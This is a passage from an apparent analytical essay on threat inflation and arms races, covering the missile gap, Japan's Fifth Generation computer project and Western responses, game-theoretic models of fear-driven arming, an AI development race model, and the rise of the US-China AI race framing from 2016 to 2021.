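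However, the decisions they examine run from the late 1960s to the present, so the study, like Wohlstetter's sample, leaves out the missile gap and Kennedy's orders, where the case for a self-fulfilling race is strongest. The American restraint they discuss is also a weak test, because McNamara stopped at 1,000 Minutemen when the United States was already far ahead, and a Soviet planner had little reason to see that as restraint.

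Some of their examples also weaken their emphasis on Moscow's independent goals. If Perle was right that the Minuteman freeze helped Soviet planners, and if American missiles in Europe brought about the treaty, then Soviet leaders paid close attention to the number and location of American missiles. The hundreds of Minutemen that Washington added after it discovered its mistake in 1961 may therefore also have affected how many missiles Moscow built.

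## Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, 1981–1992

In October 1981 the Japanese government announced a ten-year project to build a new kind of computer at an international conference in Tokyo. Japan was an American ally, published its plans and invited foreigners to take part, so other governments knew far more about the project than they had ever known about Soviet missiles. Some still overestimated it, and together they spent several times as much on their responses as Japan spent on the project.

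### What Japan set out to build

The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) began planning the project in 1979. Its planners counted four earlier generations of computers, built in turn from vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and chips with very large numbers of components. In 1982 MITI and the Japanese computer manufacturers set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) to build the fifth. ICOT employed around 100 young engineers, according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993). Companies lent it staff for three years at a time.

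ICOT based its machines on logic programming. An ordinary program lists the steps a computer must take, while a logic program lists facts and rules from which the computer works out the steps. For example, a programmer can enter who is whose parent, add the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, and ask who Mary's grandparents are. Each time the machine applies a rule, it makes one logical inference. The planners expected this kind of program to suit many processors working in parallel, since one could search the mother's side of the family while another searched the father's. They hoped such machines would understand ordinary language and reason from large stores of knowledge.

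The planners wanted a prototype with about a thousand processors that made between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences a second. These targets come from *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993), a report for the US Office of Naval Research that relays an account by the Japanese professor Koichi Furukawa. An American planning document of 1983 put the logic machines of the day at 10,000 inferences a second, so ICOT was aiming for a machine at least ten thousand times faster.

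MITI did not commit to a ten-year budget. According to ICOT's own *R&D History of the FGCS Project*, MITI planned each stage in detail only at the end of the previous one and intended funding to depend on results. Furukawa's figures show what MITI actually spent.

| Stage | Purpose | Spending (billion yen) | Average per year (billion yen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982–84 | Basic technology | 8 | 2.7 |
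| 1985–88 | Small and medium subsystems | 22 | 5.5 |
| 1989–91 | Complete prototype | 21 | 7 |
| 1992 | Evaluation and improvement | 3.6 | 3.6 |

MITI spent about 54 billion yen on the project, not counting anything the companies spent on related work. Ishikawa converts this to $417 million, at about 130 yen to the dollar, but the yen was much weaker when the project began. At the early 1980s rate of roughly 240 yen to the dollar, the first stage cost MITI about $11 million a year.

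### How it looked from abroad

The best-known warning was *The Fifth Generation* (1983), by Edward Feigenbaum, a leading artificial intelligence researcher at Stanford, and the writer Pamela McCorduck. They predicted that computers that reason with expert knowledge would dominate the industry by the 1990s. They expected Japan largely to succeed and argued that the United States would fall behind without a similar national effort. Lehmann-Haupt (1983) wrote in a *New York Times* review that the book "points with a trembling finger" at Japan's plans. Feigenbaum and McCorduck (1984) opened a piece of the same name in the magazine *Creative Computing* with the ancient Chinese strategist Sun Tzu on the importance of knowledge in war.

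Feigenbaum and McCorduck treated a list of research goals as a forecast. Nobody had yet built anything like the machine ICOT described, and MITI's record with cars and chips did not show that it could solve open problems in artificial intelligence. Their alarm was still understandable, because Japanese firms had overtaken American ones in memory chips in about ten years, and MITI had a strong reputation for picking industries and helping them succeed.

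The warnings also exaggerated the project's size. In a September 1982 proposal to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, the computer scientist Robert Kahn wrote that Japan planned to spend five times as much as the United States on general-purpose artificial intelligence. According to a press report by Schwartz, DARPA's new programme then received $50 million in its first year, more than four times MITI's annual spending on ICOT, and $95 million in its second. The encyclopaedia article *Fifth Generation Computer* puts the project's annual cost at less than 1 per cent of the electronics and communications industry's research spending. Some foreigners also confused the project with a separate MITI effort to build a very fast scientific computer, which was a more typical Japanese industrial programme.

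The project's purpose is less clear. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, argue that industrial competitiveness "was never the goal" and that Japan was paying for basic research to benefit other countries too. They were writing after the project had failed commercially, when this claim was convenient, and it is hard to believe that the manufacturers who helped set up ICOT had no interest in products. Furukawa more plausibly says that officials were debating whether to move from catching up with foreign technology to riskier original research.

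The evidence that the project was open is better, because much of it dates from the time. From the beginning, MITI asked foreign research institutes to join, and it also asked Britain to take part. ICOT received American researchers, including Evan Tick, who spent a year there on a grant from the US National Science Foundation. Tick's *ICOT Evaluation Report* (1992) compares ICOT's research environment with that of IBM's main laboratory. This openness makes it very unlikely that Japan was trying to seize the computer industry by surprise.

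### The foreign programmes

The table lists the four main responses.

| Programme | Years | Money | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Computing (US government) | 1983–93 | About $1 billion | Critical defence problems; before Congress, also Japan |
| MCC (US companies) | From 1983 | About $300 million in its first eight years | Japanese competition in chips and computers |
| Alvey (Britain) | 1984–90 | About £350 million, £200 million of it public | The Fifth Generation project |
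| ESPRIT (European Community) | First phase from 1984 | About 1.5 billion European currency units, half of it public | European firms' weakness against American and Japanese ones |

The Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) grew out of a meeting that William Norris, the chairman of Control Data Corporation, called in early 1982. He was partly responding to the alarm of Michael Dertouzos, who ran MIT's computer science laboratory. Nineteen companies had joined by the time MCC opened in September 1983. They paid for the research programmes that interested them, and for three years only a programme's funders could license its patents.

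American competition law made such cooperation risky, because a company that won an antitrust case could collect three times its losses. IBM and AT&T, which had both recently faced the Justice Department, reportedly stayed out of MCC for this reason. In 1984 Congress limited damages for joint research to actual losses, and companies had registered more than 173 research consortia by 1991. The new policy outlasted the fear of ICOT. However, the companies were worried about more than the Fifth Generation project, because they were losing the memory chip market. The Pentagon had also begun a $320 million programme to improve military chips in 1979, two years before the announcement in Tokyo.

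Britain's response was the most direct. A government mission of civil servants, academics and businessmen attended the 1981 conference and explored working with Japan, but Britain instead set up a national programme, Alvey, which funded joint research by universities and companies. ESPRIT, the European Strategic Programme on Research in Information Technology, funded similar research across national borders. Its supporters worried as much about IBM as about ICOT, so the European Community might well have created it without the Japanese project.

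### Japan as a cause and as a selling point

*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) makes the American case the best documented. DARPA commissioned the history but later withdrew its support, and Roland and Shiman drew on interviews and on papers that former officials had kept at home. Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, believed that budget cuts in the 1970s had left American computer scientists short of money just as chips, computer designs and artificial intelligence were ready to advance. When his new director, Robert Cooper, asked the staff for ideas, Kahn suggested a large research programme. The suggestion reached Cooper in the autumn of 1981, at about the time of the Tokyo conference, and Roland and Shiman treat the timing as a coincidence.

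Kahn then used Japan to justify the amount. His 1982 proposal asked for about $700 million over six years and called artificial intelligence "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field". His draft of May 1983 replaced Japan with the Soviet Union as the main threat. The plan DARPA published that October, *Strategic Computing* (1983), mentioned critical problems in defence in its title. In it, DARPA promised the armed services a vehicle that could drive itself across country, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help commanders manage battles.

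Kahn and Cooper visited Japan and concluded that its researchers were far behind the United States in artificial intelligence and on the wrong technical path. But Cooper found that the Japanese threat worked well on Congress. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he told the historians Roland and Shiman, and he admitted that he had gone to Japan to collect material for this argument. They conclude that the programme's founders believed least in the argument that did most to win Congress's support.

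Congress was easily persuaded. Feigenbaum told a House committee that reasoning machines were inevitable. In April 1983, Anthony Battista, a senior aide to the House Armed Services Committee, reminded Cooper what Japan had done to the American car industry and advised DARPA to spend substantially more than the $50 million it had requested. President Reagan signed the appropriation that December.

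Many computer scientists thought Feigenbaum was panicking, but few objected, because the money did not come out of anyone else's grant. Some of it went to Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, two young companies that Feigenbaum had helped to found. He may have fully believed his warning, but it benefited the people who would receive the money, much as high estimates of Soviet missiles had benefited the Air Force.

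Some who cited Japan were sincerely alarmed, including Dertouzos and Richard DeLauer, Cooper's superior at the Pentagon. Japan also influenced the content of the programme. DARPA's plan promised "new-generation" computing, and Kahn's May 1983 draft set a target of 100 million inferences a second for logic machines by 1990, the bottom of ICOT's own range. The evidence suggests that Kahn would have proposed some version of the programme without the Japanese project, and that Reagan's rising defence budget would have given it a good chance of being funded. Japan probably increased the funding and made it easier to win Congress's approval.

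### What the programmes delivered

ICOT built five models of a working parallel inference machine, the largest with 512 processors, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum. That was about half the planned number of processors. Furukawa's figures imply that each processor could make roughly 200,000 inferences a second, so the largest machine would have reached the bottom of the target range only if no processor ever had to wait for another. ICOT also created new programming languages and gave Japanese researchers close ties with colleagues abroad. It did not produce a computer that understood ordinary speech or that companies wanted to buy.

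In June 1992 the Japanese government offered the project's software free to anyone, including foreigners. Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan* reproduces a *New York Times* report from that week, which said the project was fizzling out after costing $400 million but had trained hundreds of engineers, perhaps thousands. Fuchi, ICOT's head, said that people who had once called the project reckless now criticised it for missing its grand goals.

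The American programme missed its grand goals too. DARPA cancelled the self-driving vehicle and the pilot's assistant, though a related vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University kept running. The Navy received two useful planning systems, and speech recognition research met or exceeded its targets. Some people claimed that DART, a program for planning military transport, was worth enough in the 1991 Gulf War to repay everything DARPA had spent on artificial intelligence in the programme. By then DARPA had stopped pursuing machine intelligence and turned to fast parallel computers for scientific work. Thinking Machines, the company that made the best known of these computers, later stopped making hardware.

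MCC's membership turned over during its first eight years, and the consortium never became the national champion its founders had imagined. British universities and companies learned to work together through Alvey, but the programme did not rescue the British computer industry. In 1990, the year it ended, Japan's Fujitsu bought 80 per cent of ICL, Britain's largest computer maker. ESPRIT was still funding joint research in the early 1990s, on a much wider range of subjects than the one that had made ICOT famous.

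### Why logic machines lost to ordinary processors

ICOT's first difficulty was with logic programming itself. It began with Prolog, a European language that tries one rule at a time and goes back to try another if the first fails. This is hard to do on many processors at once, because one processor may have to undo work that others are already using. ICOT therefore designed a new language in which the machine chooses one rule that fits and never goes back. This language suited parallel hardware but was less convenient than Prolog in some ways, because programmers who wanted the machine to explore alternatives had to program the search themselves.

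The second difficulty was that ordinary processors were improving quickly. Furukawa estimated that the number of components on a chip quadrupled every three years. If processor speed also quadrupled every three years, a logic machine that started out running logic programs four times as fast as an ordinary processor would lose its lead in three years. If its designers took four years to replace it, customers would do better to wait and buy an ordinary computer. Intel and its competitors could also spread the cost of each new chip over millions of buyers, while ICOT was designing for a handful of laboratories.

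Most of the programs ICOT gave away ran properly only on its own machines. A version for ordinary Unix computers was good enough for learning the language but too slow for large programs. Japan therefore spent the two years after the main project rewriting the software for ordinary computers, so ICOT's own researchers gave up on special hardware.

American researchers made a similar mistake. DARPA bought them machines specially built for LISP, the usual language of American artificial intelligence, just as the field was turning to general-purpose workstations. Frederick Brooks, who had led software development for IBM's System/360 computers, had already recommended concentrating on powerful microcomputers, which the market was improving, in a 1984 report for the Pentagon. He feared that the programme would waste "a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems that were not ready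 to be solved.

The evaluators who assessed ICOT disagreed about how much its management was to blame. Tick reports that most foreign reviewers admired the vision and considered the uncompetitive hardware the main failure. *Evaluation of the FGCS Project* argues that MITI ran basic research like an industrial development project, with fixed phases and hardware milestones, so engineers had to keep building machines after the market had moved on. That argument is persuasive, but a more flexible plan would not have created customers. Even with far more money, Strategic Computing could not build the general-purpose expert systems (programs that imitate a specialist's judgement by applying rules) that a fast logic machine would have run.

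### An overestimate without a spiral

Foreign governments overestimated the project. The American lead over Japan in artificial intelligence and software grew during the 1980s. In 1981 the error was mostly honest, because nobody could know which approach to computing would succeed. By 1983 it had become threat inflation in Washington, because Cooper was warning Congress of a danger that he had investigated and did not believe in. This is closer to Kaufmann's picture of officials choosing evidence to fit a policy than anything in the record of the bomber or missile gaps.

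The overestimate of Japan's project was decisive in securing funding for Alvey, important for MCC, and helpful but probably not essential for Strategic Computing. Strategic Computing lost funding in 1986 and 1987 because of general cuts to the federal budget, and DARPA changed the programme's aims because its own researchers had missed them. Neither change followed from news about ICOT, which suggests that fear of Japan no longer kept the programme going.

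It is harder to say whether the spending was excessive. Strategic Computing and MCC together cost about three times as much as ICOT, more than an accurate view of ICOT would have justified as a way of keeping up. But research, unlike a missile built to match a rival's, is useful even without a rival. The speech recognition work and the training of computer scientists may have been worth paying for anyway. The clearest waste was in the parts that most resembled ICOT's plan, such as the machines built for one kind of program.

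Japan did not change course in reply. MITI's spending on the project more than doubled after the American and European programmes began, but the increase came as the project moved from basic research to building subsystems and then a full prototype, an order its planners had settled before any foreign government responded. ICOT kept its targets and continued to welcome foreign researchers. The project's extra year was for evaluating and improving the finished system. In Richardson's terms, *l*, the strength of Japan's reaction to the other side's effort, was close to zero.

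Part of the reason is that Japan had little to fear. An American missile programme could make the Soviet Union less safe, but a better American computer did not endanger Japan, and Japanese companies could buy one. Japan also had other reasons to continue, such as wanting to be known for original science. The fifth question, whether the rival would have done the same anyway, is unusually easy to answer here, because Japan had already decided on its programme and carried it out more or less as planned. The alarm led to several expensive programmes abroad but no race with Japan. Later claims about Chinese AI again treated a rival's published goals as a forecast.

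## Why governments overestimate rivals, and when fear alone starts a race

The Americans who overestimated Soviet bombers, Soviet missiles and Japanese computers had different evidence and motives. Scholars have proposed several general causes for such errors, and each fits some cases better than others. But an overestimate doesn't always start a race. Game theorists have worked out when fear is enough to make governments arm even though nearly all of them would rather not.

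### Secrecy and the cost of being wrong

A government that knows little about a rival has good reason to plan for more than it expects to find. Suppose analysts think a rival may have anything from 0 to 500 missiles, with every number equally likely. Suppose also that each missile they fail to plan for does nine times as much harm as each one they plan for needlessly. They should then plan for 450 missiles, which has a 90 per cent chance of being high enough, although the average of the possible numbers is 250. If satellites narrow the range to between 0 and 50, the planning figure falls to 45.

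So caution can nearly double an estimate even when nobody is biased. It becomes a problem when officials present the planning figure, 450, as what they believe the rival has, as happened with the worst-case missile estimate of 1957. The calculation also assumes that a needless missile only wastes money. If the rival builds in response, and this makes each needless missile three times as harmful, the best planning figure falls to 375. The American estimators whom Garthoff described left out that harm because they thought an overestimate would merely buy too much defence.

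Secrecy explains why the errors of the 1950s were so large and why they shrank after satellites began photographing Soviet bases. It cannot explain the alarm over Japan's computers, because Japan published its plans.

### Who gains from an alarm, and who bluffs

The Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions* argues that American power spreads the costs of an ambitious foreign policy thinly and concentrates its benefits, so the people who profit from a threat organise to promote it and hardly anyone organises against them. The Minuteman III programme, for example, cost about $12 billion, or roughly $60 for each American. Few taxpayers would lobby over $60, but the Air Force and its contractors had a strong incentive to lobby for the programme. This also helps explain why fears tend to outlast the dangers that caused them.

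The best evidence for this explanation is the August 1960 estimate, in which the Air Force expected more than three times as many Soviet missiles as the Army and Navy did. But by 1967 the Air Force had accepted a forecast that turned out too low, so its interests did not always decide its estimates. Politicians could also gain from overestimates. The Arms Control Association treats the missile gap as an example of how election politics can harm threat assessment.

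Sometimes the rival wants to look stronger than it is, as Khrushchev did. Missy Cummings, an AI expert cited in the Bulletin, argues that a country could fake advances in AI fairly easily and lead others to spend heavily on copying abilities that may be unachievable. Bluffing works best with things that outsiders cannot count, so Khrushchev's claims lost credibility once satellites could photograph missile sites.

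### Habits of thought

In a 2009 article, the political scientist Jonathan Renshon treated the missile gap as a case of biased overestimation. One bias that fits the record is mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival will make the same choices you would. The Strategy Bridge attributes the bomber forecasts to this bias. Because Washington had a large fleet of intercontinental bombers, American analysts expected Moscow to build one too, although the Soviet Union had little experience of long-range bombing.

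Mirror-imaging can also make estimates too low. The assumption that Moscow shared American views on how few missiles were enough contributed to the long series of underestimates that Wohlstetter (1974) documented.

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), an assessment of about 2,000 national security officials, describes a dispute between realists, who expect officials to judge uncertainty without bias, and political psychologists, who think officials are too sure of their judgements. Overconfidence explains why estimates changed slowly when the evidence changed, but not why the first estimates were high, since an overconfident analyst may be too sure of a low figure as easily as a high one. The high estimates must have had another cause, such as fear or self-interest.

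### Iraq as a test of public debate

In a democracy, open debate is supposed to correct such mistakes. Journalists, independent experts and opposition politicians examine the government's claims, and voters, who would have to fight and pay for a war, reject the weak ones. Political scientists call this the marketplace of ideas.

Kaufmann tested the theory against the American debate over invading Iraq and concluded that the marketplace of ideas had failed. Critics could have refuted nearly all the Bush administration's main claims with information that existed before the war. Yet in late 2002, 70 to 90 per cent of Americans told pollsters that Saddam Hussein would eventually attack the United States with weapons of mass destruction. Support for an invasion rose from about 50 per cent in August 2002 to 66 per cent in March 2003.

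Part of Kaufmann's explanation is that the administration shifted the debate to a different threat. Most experts agreed that the United States could stop Iraq from attacking its neighbours, so officials argued instead that Saddam might attack Americans, perhaps through terrorists. People who had been content to contain him then had to reconsider. The White House also controlled the intelligence. In October 2002 it released part of an official estimate but withheld forty caveats and dissents until July 2003. Few critics could match a president's authority on national security, and the press did little to help them. In two weeks of network television news before the war, only 4 per cent of the people quoted were Americans who expressed doubts about the policy. Kaufmann's last reason is the fear that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001.

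The political scientist Ronald Krebs thought that this fear mattered most. *Selling the Market Short?* (Krebs and Kaufmann, 2005) sets out the two men's competing explanations. Krebs, quoted in Duck of Minerva's *Was effective opposition to the Iraq War impossible?* (2005), argued that after the attacks Americans thought about what was possible rather than probable, which left the Democrats without a winning argument. Daniel Nexon, who wrote the article, broadly agreed but saw a danger of circular reasoning, because the opposition's failure does not prove that no opposition could have succeeded.

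The missile gap suggests that neither explanation is complete. There had been no attack on American soil in the late 1950s, and the president, who had authority and access to intelligence, was trying to calm the public, but the opposition still won the argument. In both cases, most people could not see the evidence. Eisenhower could not publish the U-2 photographs, and Bush's officials did not publish the dissents. A government and its critics can correct each other's errors only if the public can see the evidence they disagree about.

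Kaufmann warned against predicting the future from a single case, but there are others. Cavanaugh's *From the "Red Juggernaut" to Iraqi WMD* (2007) examines threat inflation in the early estimates of the Soviet Union, the escalation in Vietnam, and Iraq. Freedman's *War in Iraq* (2004) describes "a long tradition of overstatement" when leaders ask the public for sacrifices. False beliefs about a threat can also be very slow to correct. A year after the invasion of Iraq, when searches had found no weapons of mass destruction, 57 per cent of Americans still believed that Iraq had possessed them.

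### Whether a buildup suited the situation

States can end up in an arms race without anyone having made a mistake. In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, Glaser (2004) judges a buildup by whether it was the best way for a state to protect its security and other vital interests. By that standard, if the state's situation called for more arms, arming was right even if it provoked a war. Glaser calls a buildup suboptimal if it suited the situation poorly. Such a buildup makes the state less safe, and any race that follows makes war more likely than it needed to be.

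It seems fairest to judge a government by what it knew or could have found out, because otherwise we would blame it for bad luck. By this standard, the 400 Minutemen that McNamara added after the intelligence agencies had corrected their estimate look suboptimal, since Kennedy's own advisers doubted that the country needed so large a force. The Manhattan Project is harder to judge, because it looks unnecessary against Germany only with hindsight.

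A state's security depends partly on its rival's motives. Glaser (2024) notes in *Fear Factor* that deterrence, the standard advice for dealing with a greedy state, runs into the security dilemma when the rival is merely insecure. So a government could count a rival's missiles correctly but misjudge why the rival built them, and then build a force that makes its own country less safe.

### How fear of a few can arm everyone

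In the Stag Hunt, a government holds back if it is confident enough that its rival will. Baliga and Sjöström ask what happens when governments are almost, but not completely, certain that their rivals prefer peace. They take the idea from the economist Thomas Schelling, who imagined going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting an armed burglar. Both would rather the burglar left quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

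In one model of an arms race, two governments decide at the same time whether to build a new weapon. If neither builds, both get zero. A government that builds pays a cost that only it knows, including what its leaders could otherwise have done with the money. It also gains a little if its rival does not build. A government that holds back while its rival builds suffers a large loss.

Some invented numbers illustrate the model. Suppose a government gains 8 if it alone is armed and loses 1,000 if it alone is unarmed. The cost of arming varies between governments from 0 to 800, with every value equally likely. A government whose cost is below 8 does better by arming, whatever its rival does. Only 1 per cent of governments are like this, and the other 99 per cent would rather that nobody armed.

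A government with a cost of 15 knows there is a 1 per cent chance that its rival is one of those that always arm. If it holds back, its expected loss is 1 per cent of 1,000, or 10. If it arms, it pays 15 but has a 99 per cent chance of gaining 8, so its expected loss is about 7. It therefore arms, as does every government with a cost below about 18, which is 2.2 per cent of them. Every government can work this out, so each now faces a 2.2 per cent chance of meeting an armed rival, and those with slightly higher costs decide to arm as well.

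| Step in the reasoning | Share of governments that arm |
|---|---|
| Start | 1% |
| 1 | 2% |
| 2 | 4% |
| 5 | 11% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 12 | 64% |
| 14 | 100% |

All of this reasoning happens before anyone has built a weapon. In the end every government arms, and all are worse off than if none had.

Baliga and Sjöström show that fear spreads to every government if, for every possible cost of arming, the share of governments with lower costs multiplied by the loss from being caught unarmed is at least as large as that cost. In the example, the product is always 1.25 times the cost, so the condition holds. But if 99 per cent of governments had costs between 400 and 800, fear of the other 1 per cent would persuade none of them to arm.

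The doubts in the model are accurate, and even small ones can be enough to start a race. An overestimate matters most when fear would otherwise have stopped spreading. Suppose 99 per cent of governments have costs between 400 and 800, but everyone wrongly believes that 40 per cent of governments arm regardless. Those with costs just above 400 then arm, and the fear spreads to the rest.

Real governments probably do not behave so neatly. The result requires many governments that differ only slightly in their reluctance to arm, so that each round of arming frightens a few more into joining. Andrew Kydd's 1997 model has only two kinds of state, greedy ones that want war and security seekers that want peace. As Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge, security seekers in that model have no reason to arm if greedy states are rare enough. The result also assumes that a rival's arming makes a government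 keener to arm. Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, find that one side's toughness makes the other tougher if conflict does little harm and striking first brings a large advantage. Otherwise, it tends to make the other back down.

### When talk is enough

Baliga and Sjöström then allow each government to send a friendly or a tough message before it decides whether to arm. The messages might seem useless, because they bind nobody and sending one has no direct consequences. Every government also wants its rival to hold back, so it has a reason to sound friendly whatever it plans to do.

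But the messages can work if governments that are moderately inclined to arm have a reason to sound tough. Peaceful governments send a friendly message because they want peace, and the most aggressive send one because they hope to arm against a rival that trusts them. Moderately inclined governments care most about matching their rival, and a tough message lets them find out what it will do.

| Messages sent | Result |
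|---|---|
| Both tough | Neither arms |
| One tough, one friendly | Both arm |
| Both friendly | Peaceful governments hold back, aggressive ones arm |

After two friendly messages, each government knows that its rival is not in the middle group. Fear of the few aggressive governments would have spread through that group to the peaceful majority, so it no longer spreads. In the example with costs from 0 to 800, about 80 per cent of governments are peaceful, 6 per cent are in the middle and 14 per cent are aggressive. The messages raise the chance that both governments hold back from zero to about 65 per cent. That chance approaches 100 per cent as the gain from being the only one armed shrinks towards zero, which also shrinks the share of governments that always arm towards zero.

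The drawback is that a peaceful government will sometimes trust an aggressive one. Baliga and Sjöström's example is the naval agreement of 1935, which limited the German fleet to 35 per cent of the British. Hitler did not intend to keep to it. Their example of a tough government that later made peace is less convincing. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an evil empire and later signed arms control agreements, but in between the United States built many weapons. In the model, two governments that both sound tough do not build them.

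Inflated estimates make talk much less useful. Aggressive governments also send friendly messages, so these reassure only a listener who thinks aggressive governments are rare. Officials who believe their rival is probably aggressive will expect friendly messages from it and arm anyway.

### Restraint as a signal

Yarhi-Milo describes a more sceptical view of talk, in which observers should ignore statements that a government could make just as easily with bad intentions as with good ones. A large unilateral cut in arms is better evidence of intentions, because a government planning to attack would be giving up weapons it needs, while one that wants only to be safe would be giving up some protection.

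Kydd's model applies this reasoning to arms races. When a state builds more weapons, its rivals have good reason to be more afraid, even if they have none of the biases Jervis described. A state that wants only security can therefore hold back to show that it is not greedy. Kydd found that weak states, and states for which an arms race and a war would be very costly, are especially likely to do so. But as the political scientist James Fearon points out, models of this kind allow only one round of arming, so we can learn little from them about a competition that lasts for decades.

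Restraint can reassure a rival only if the rival notices it. The Soviet Union built very few ICBMs before 1962, but it hid this and boasted of mass production, so its restraint did not reassure the United States. Better intelligence would have helped.

Baliga and Sjöström give a further reason to want better intelligence. In their model, the fear cannot spread if everyone knows what one government's costs are. In the example, a government known to have a cost above about 18, as about 98 per cent do, could safely hold back, and so could its rival, unless the rival was one of the 1 per cent. The knowledge has to be shared, however, because a government secretly found to be peaceful would not know that its rival trusts it.

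### When knowing more makes a race worse

The opposite can happen when the winner takes everything. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI. Precautions slow a team down, but an AI built without them may cause a disaster. In the model, the danger tends to grow as the teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities.

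A simple version has two teams, each equally likely to have any capability between 0 and 2. Each team chooses a level of precaution between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI will be safe. A team's score is its capability minus its precaution, and the team with the higher score wins. Suppose each team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. If each team chooses its best response to the other, the risks are as follows.

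| What the teams know | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 33% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42% |

Teams that know neither side's capability take full precautions, because cutting them would improve their chance of winning too little to justify the risk. A team that knows only its own capability cuts precautions if it is weak. When both teams know both capabilities, the one that is behind is willing to take no precautions, since losing is as bad as a disaster. A leader that is ahead by 0.3 can then take precautions of at most 0.3 without losing. If the teams are level, neither can take any without losing.

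Secrecy is not always safer than full knowledge. If each team minds its rival's victory only half as much as a disaster, and capabilities range only from 0 to 0.5, the risk is 50 per cent when teams know nobody's strength, 78 per cent when each knows only its own, and 67 per cent when each knows everyone's. The first case is unrealistic, since a team always knows something about its own work. In a later model by Stafford and colleagues, which Hatz (2025) reviews in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, closely matched competitors are again particularly dangerous. The model also suggests that spending on safety can increase the risk by encouraging teams to use immature systems sooner.

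Whether information about a rival makes a race safer depends on what the information is about. In the AI model, a leader with a given lead can take twice the precautions, up to the maximum, if both teams mind losing half as much. Evidence that a rival's aims are tolerable therefore makes the race safer. Accurate news that the rival has nearly caught up makes it more dangerous, and a false report is just as harmful. A leader that knows it is a full point ahead can take every precaution, but it will take none if it wrongly believes its rival is level, even if the rival never reacts.

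## How an AI race with China became an American policy premise, 2016–2021

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game of Chinese origin that computers mastered almost two decades after chess. In May 2017 a stronger version won all three games against Ke Jie, the Chinese player ranked first in the world. The investor Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google's business in China, called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment". Less than two months after Ke's defeat, the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. By early 2021 a commission created by the US Congress had made competition with China the basis of its advice on AI.

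### What each government read about the other

Between the two matches, the Obama White House published three reports on AI, two in October 2016 and one in December. One of the October reports, a research strategy, compared how many papers each country published on deep learning, the method behind AlphaGo, and noted that China had overtaken the United States as the largest source. A count of papers is a weak measure of ability, but it gave American officials a reason to watch China before the Chinese government had a national AI plan.

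In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, opened its New Generation AI Development Plan by calling AI a new focus of international competition and observing that the major developed countries were rushing out AI strategies. Much of the plan covers the same ground as the American research strategy, including cooperation between people and machines, technical standards, safety, ethics and worker training. AI researchers asked for advice in 2016 would have suggested a similar list, so the overlap is weak evidence of copying. China had also issued a three-year AI plan in May 2016, before any of the White House reports. The American documents probably gave Chinese officials an argument for a larger programme, as Japan's plans had given American officials one in the 1980s.

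By then the Obama reports were a poor guide to American policy. Obama had left office in January 2017, and in May President Trump's first full budget proposed cutting the National Science Foundation by about a tenth. Any Chinese official who read the reports as settled national strategy would have overestimated the American government's commitment to AI, though not that of American companies.

Military writers were also picking up fears from each other. In 2016 Robert Work, the US deputy secretary of defense, asked what the United States would do if its rivals handed decisions to machines that were faster than people, even if the decisions were bad. On 18 March that year, three days after AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol ended, Chen Hanghui of a Chinese army college published an article on how AI would change the rules of war. Some Chinese scholars imagined a "battlefield singularity", when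 combat moves too fast for human decisions, and the American analyst Elsa Kania used the phrase as the title of her 2017 report on Chinese military AI. Within two years, this Chinese speculation about war in general had become an American forecast about China, as the trade press reported in Shephard Media's *China's AI revolution threatens US* that China's AI could "effectively destroy the American military by 2030".

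### The reception of the 2017 plan

The State Council set goals for China to keep pace with the leading countries in AI by 2020, make major breakthroughs and lead in some areas by 2025, and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, told a Washington conference in November 2017 that China would catch up by 2020, be better than the United States by 2025 and dominate the industry by 2030, adding that the Chinese government had said so itself. Feigenbaum and McCorduck had likewise treated Japan's research goals as forecasts.

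Cold War language soon became common. In January 2018 the press obtained a memo in which a National Security Council official argued for a government-built wireless network and wrote of "China's 21st Century Manhattan Project". Hass and Balin, of the Brookings Institution, described near-daily comparisons with the Cold War and frequent talk of an arms race under Trump. However, Michael Griffin, the Pentagon's head of research, said in 2018, while asking for more money, that there might be an AI arms race but that the United States was not yet in it.

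Some of the American effort predated the Chinese plan. Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme to analyse drone video with AI, began three months earlier, in April 2017. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan led it and later set up the Pentagon's Joint AI Center (*Written Testimony of Lieutenant General John (Jack) N.T. Shanahan*, 2023). Alarm over the plan cannot explain Maven, though it made later requests easier to defend.

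### Sales targets mistaken for spending

The State Council also set targets for the size of the core AI industry, which was to reach 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. Americans usually rounded the last figure, about $145 billion, to $150 billion and often quoted it as the amount the Chinese government would spend. But the size of an industry is mostly what its companies sell, and the government need not pay for that.

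*Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (Acharya and Arnold, 2019), published in December 2019 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), estimated what the Chinese government actually spent. It began with the Ministry of Finance's accounts for 2018, which show 437 billion yuan ($63 billion) of spending on research and development. The accounts do not identify AI spending, so Acharya and Arnold estimated its share from two programmes that describe their projects.

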